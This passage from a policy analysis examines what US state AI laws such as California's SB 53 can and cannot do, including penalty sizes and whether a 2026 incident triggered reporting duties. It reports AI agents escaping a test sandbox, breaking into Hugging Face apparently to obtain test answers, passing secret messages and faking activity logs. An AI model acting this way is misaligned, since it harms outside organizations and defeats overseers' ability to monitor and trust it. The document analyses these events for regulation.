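State law cannot give evaluators access to the federal secrets that some safety tests depend on. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, evaluators must know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. State officials can get security clearances only through the federal government, which also decides what they may see. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that states often lack "the resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" for national security work. They expect federal officials to take the lead, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model.

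States also cannot make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for a binding agreement with a foreign government. California could sign a nonbinding memorandum with Britain on AI research, but it could not commit the United States to limits on training or to joint inspections. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Office will soon receive AI incident information that could help American officials. EU law allows this information to be shared with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, but the federal government would have to sign one for the United States.

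Finally, a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress permits it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a Post Office driver who had no Maryland driver's license, because a state could not make a federal employee get its approval before doing his job. Biden's rules for national security agencies forbade them to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. If a president withdrew that rule, no state could impose it on the Pentagon.

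Companies that sell to the government have less protection from state law than the government itself. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require companies shipping liquor to military bases to label the bottles and report the shipments. California can therefore make OpenAI publish a safety framework even if the Army buys its models. But it could not place special burdens on defense contractors or tell the Army which models to buy.

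### Powers the states chose not to use

None of the three frontier AI laws expressly lets an official stop a deployment, and none sets a safety standard that a model must meet.

California could try to stop a release indirectly if the company's own framework promised to withhold any model that passed a certain danger threshold. Releasing such a model would then violate SB 53, and the state's attorney general could ask a judge to enforce the promise under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. No court has ruled on this use of the law, and it depends on the company having made such a promise.

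The penalties are small for the companies that matter most. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 again. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a court agreed and counted one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million.

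Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so it takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue:

- one maximum penalty in California is 0.002 percent of revenue, or about ten and a half minutes of sales;
- the combined maximum for a repeated failure to report one incident in all three states is $7 million, or about 74 minutes of sales;
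- the EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would be $1.5 billion.

A small penalty can still work when obeying the law costs even less, as it does for filing an incident report, but it is a weak deterrent when obeying would delay a product. Suppose a company's framework required another month of testing, but releasing the model immediately would earn the company an extra $100 million. If it skipped the testing and paid the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, it would still be $99 million better off. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws might change that calculation.

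Enforcement also takes staff, and the states have published little about how many they have. In California, developers send their reports through a portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center already coordinates the response to cyberattacks across the state, where more than 1,300 water districts may need its help. New York's AI office and its attorney general's AI unit were both still hiring in the fall of 2026.

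John Lindsay of OpenAI told California legislators that outside specialists were helping the company examine billions of agent actions from the Hugging Face incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A small state office would need contractors or many more technical staff to independently check an investigation of that size.

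### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. Its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

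Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. For the fourth, deception by a model, an incident must meet three conditions.

| What SB 53 requires | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causes death or injury | No, because no one is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, because the known damage was far below the threshold of $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
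| A developer's loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, for lack of any known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably |
| The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it | Probably |
| The deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

When Arnold and Llerena analyzed the attack in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The research group METR published stronger evidence from its investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

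The act's exception for tests covers only those designed to produce the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it describes the act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

A court could reasonably decide either way on the remaining part of the definition, catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But it requires increased risk, not actual harm. The agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of behavior.

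California's officials decided that the attack did not qualify. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs. The hearing focused on deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses. The legislature's background paper described the reporting duty in those terms too, and left out deception, the one category that might have applied.

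The public does not know whether any company filed a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any, but he did not answer directly. He said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that officials had learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so if SB 53 required a report, the 15-day deadline would have passed by 5 August. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

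The state's cybersecurity center responded by briefing developers on their reporting duties, writing procedures for future incidents and coordinating with the FBI and other federal agencies. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the state attorney general opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an industry-wide investigation, which Singh calls the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents.

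California might not have learned much from a filed report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Officials would still have needed to know how OpenAI detected the attack, whether it had seen earlier warnings, and how hard the agents were to stop. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, answered some of these questions, but only within limits OpenAI set. Mission Local reports that the two groups could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response.

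Requiring reports of harmless incidents would still not cover every incident, because SB 53's incident definition covers only frontier models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. To cover such models, the state might also have to lower its computing threshold for frontier models.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, since SB 1047 listed both autonomous behavior that no user had requested and serious failures of a developer's controls. But it too required a demonstrable increase in the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same objection. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets and that federal regulation was the better approach.

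The federal duty that Trump revoked would not have required OpenAI to report the attack either. But it required developers to give federal officials their test results, so those officials might have known more about the models' hacking ability.

In early September, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and colleagues from both parties also urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

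### What could a later federal government use?

State laws can also prepare for future federal policy. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experiment can give federal policymakers real-world evidence. It can also give them tested legal language and officials who know how to use that language.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have already drawn on the language of all three state laws. Engadget reports that OpenAI has suggested state laws could become the blueprint for a "national standard".

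The evidence is less impressive so far, because the most important facts about the 2026 attacks came from voluntary disclosures. But the attacks revealed a flaw in the reporting rule that three states had copied. A later Congress can avoid that flaw, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

Arnold and Llerena consider assessments of unreleased models especially relevant to national security. But SB 53's clause on sharing reports with federal officials does not mention companies' summaries of these assessments, according to the text on CounselStack. They also warn that a company may skip or weaken an assessment if it has to report the results but no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment. That could leave the state with very little to share with federal officials.

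There are still only a few trained officials, and they cannot gain experience with classified tests unless the federal government gives them access. All of these benefits also depend on the federal government taking up AI policy again, and they don't protect anyone until it does.

### How much of Biden's policy can states replace?

The table separates what states could lawfully do from what the three frontier laws require. The first four rows come from the reporting duty that Trump revoked on his first day in office.

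| Federal policy under Biden | Could states replace it? | Do the three frontier laws replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of training runs | Yes | No |
| Results of safety tests | Yes, except where the tests are classified | Partly, through summaries |
| Reports on how developers protect model weights | Yes | Partly, through published frameworks |
| Location and capacity of large computing clusters | Yes, for clusters within the state | No |
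| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | No | No |
| Limits on exports of chips and model weights | No | No |

In the model of the hedge, *v* is the share of a lost federal protection that state law replaces. It is zero for the last two rows, however many states pass laws. It could be high for the reporting duty, but the states have so far replaced only part of that duty.

The simplest improvement would be to require developers to give advance notice of training runs and submit full test results. Neither requirement needs federal permission, and a state could keep the information confidential. Test results are mostly facts about past events, so a state could probably defend requiring them against a free speech challenge more easily than it could defend requiring the public safety frameworks it already demands. But its officials would need the technical skill to understand the results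 and the authority to act on them.
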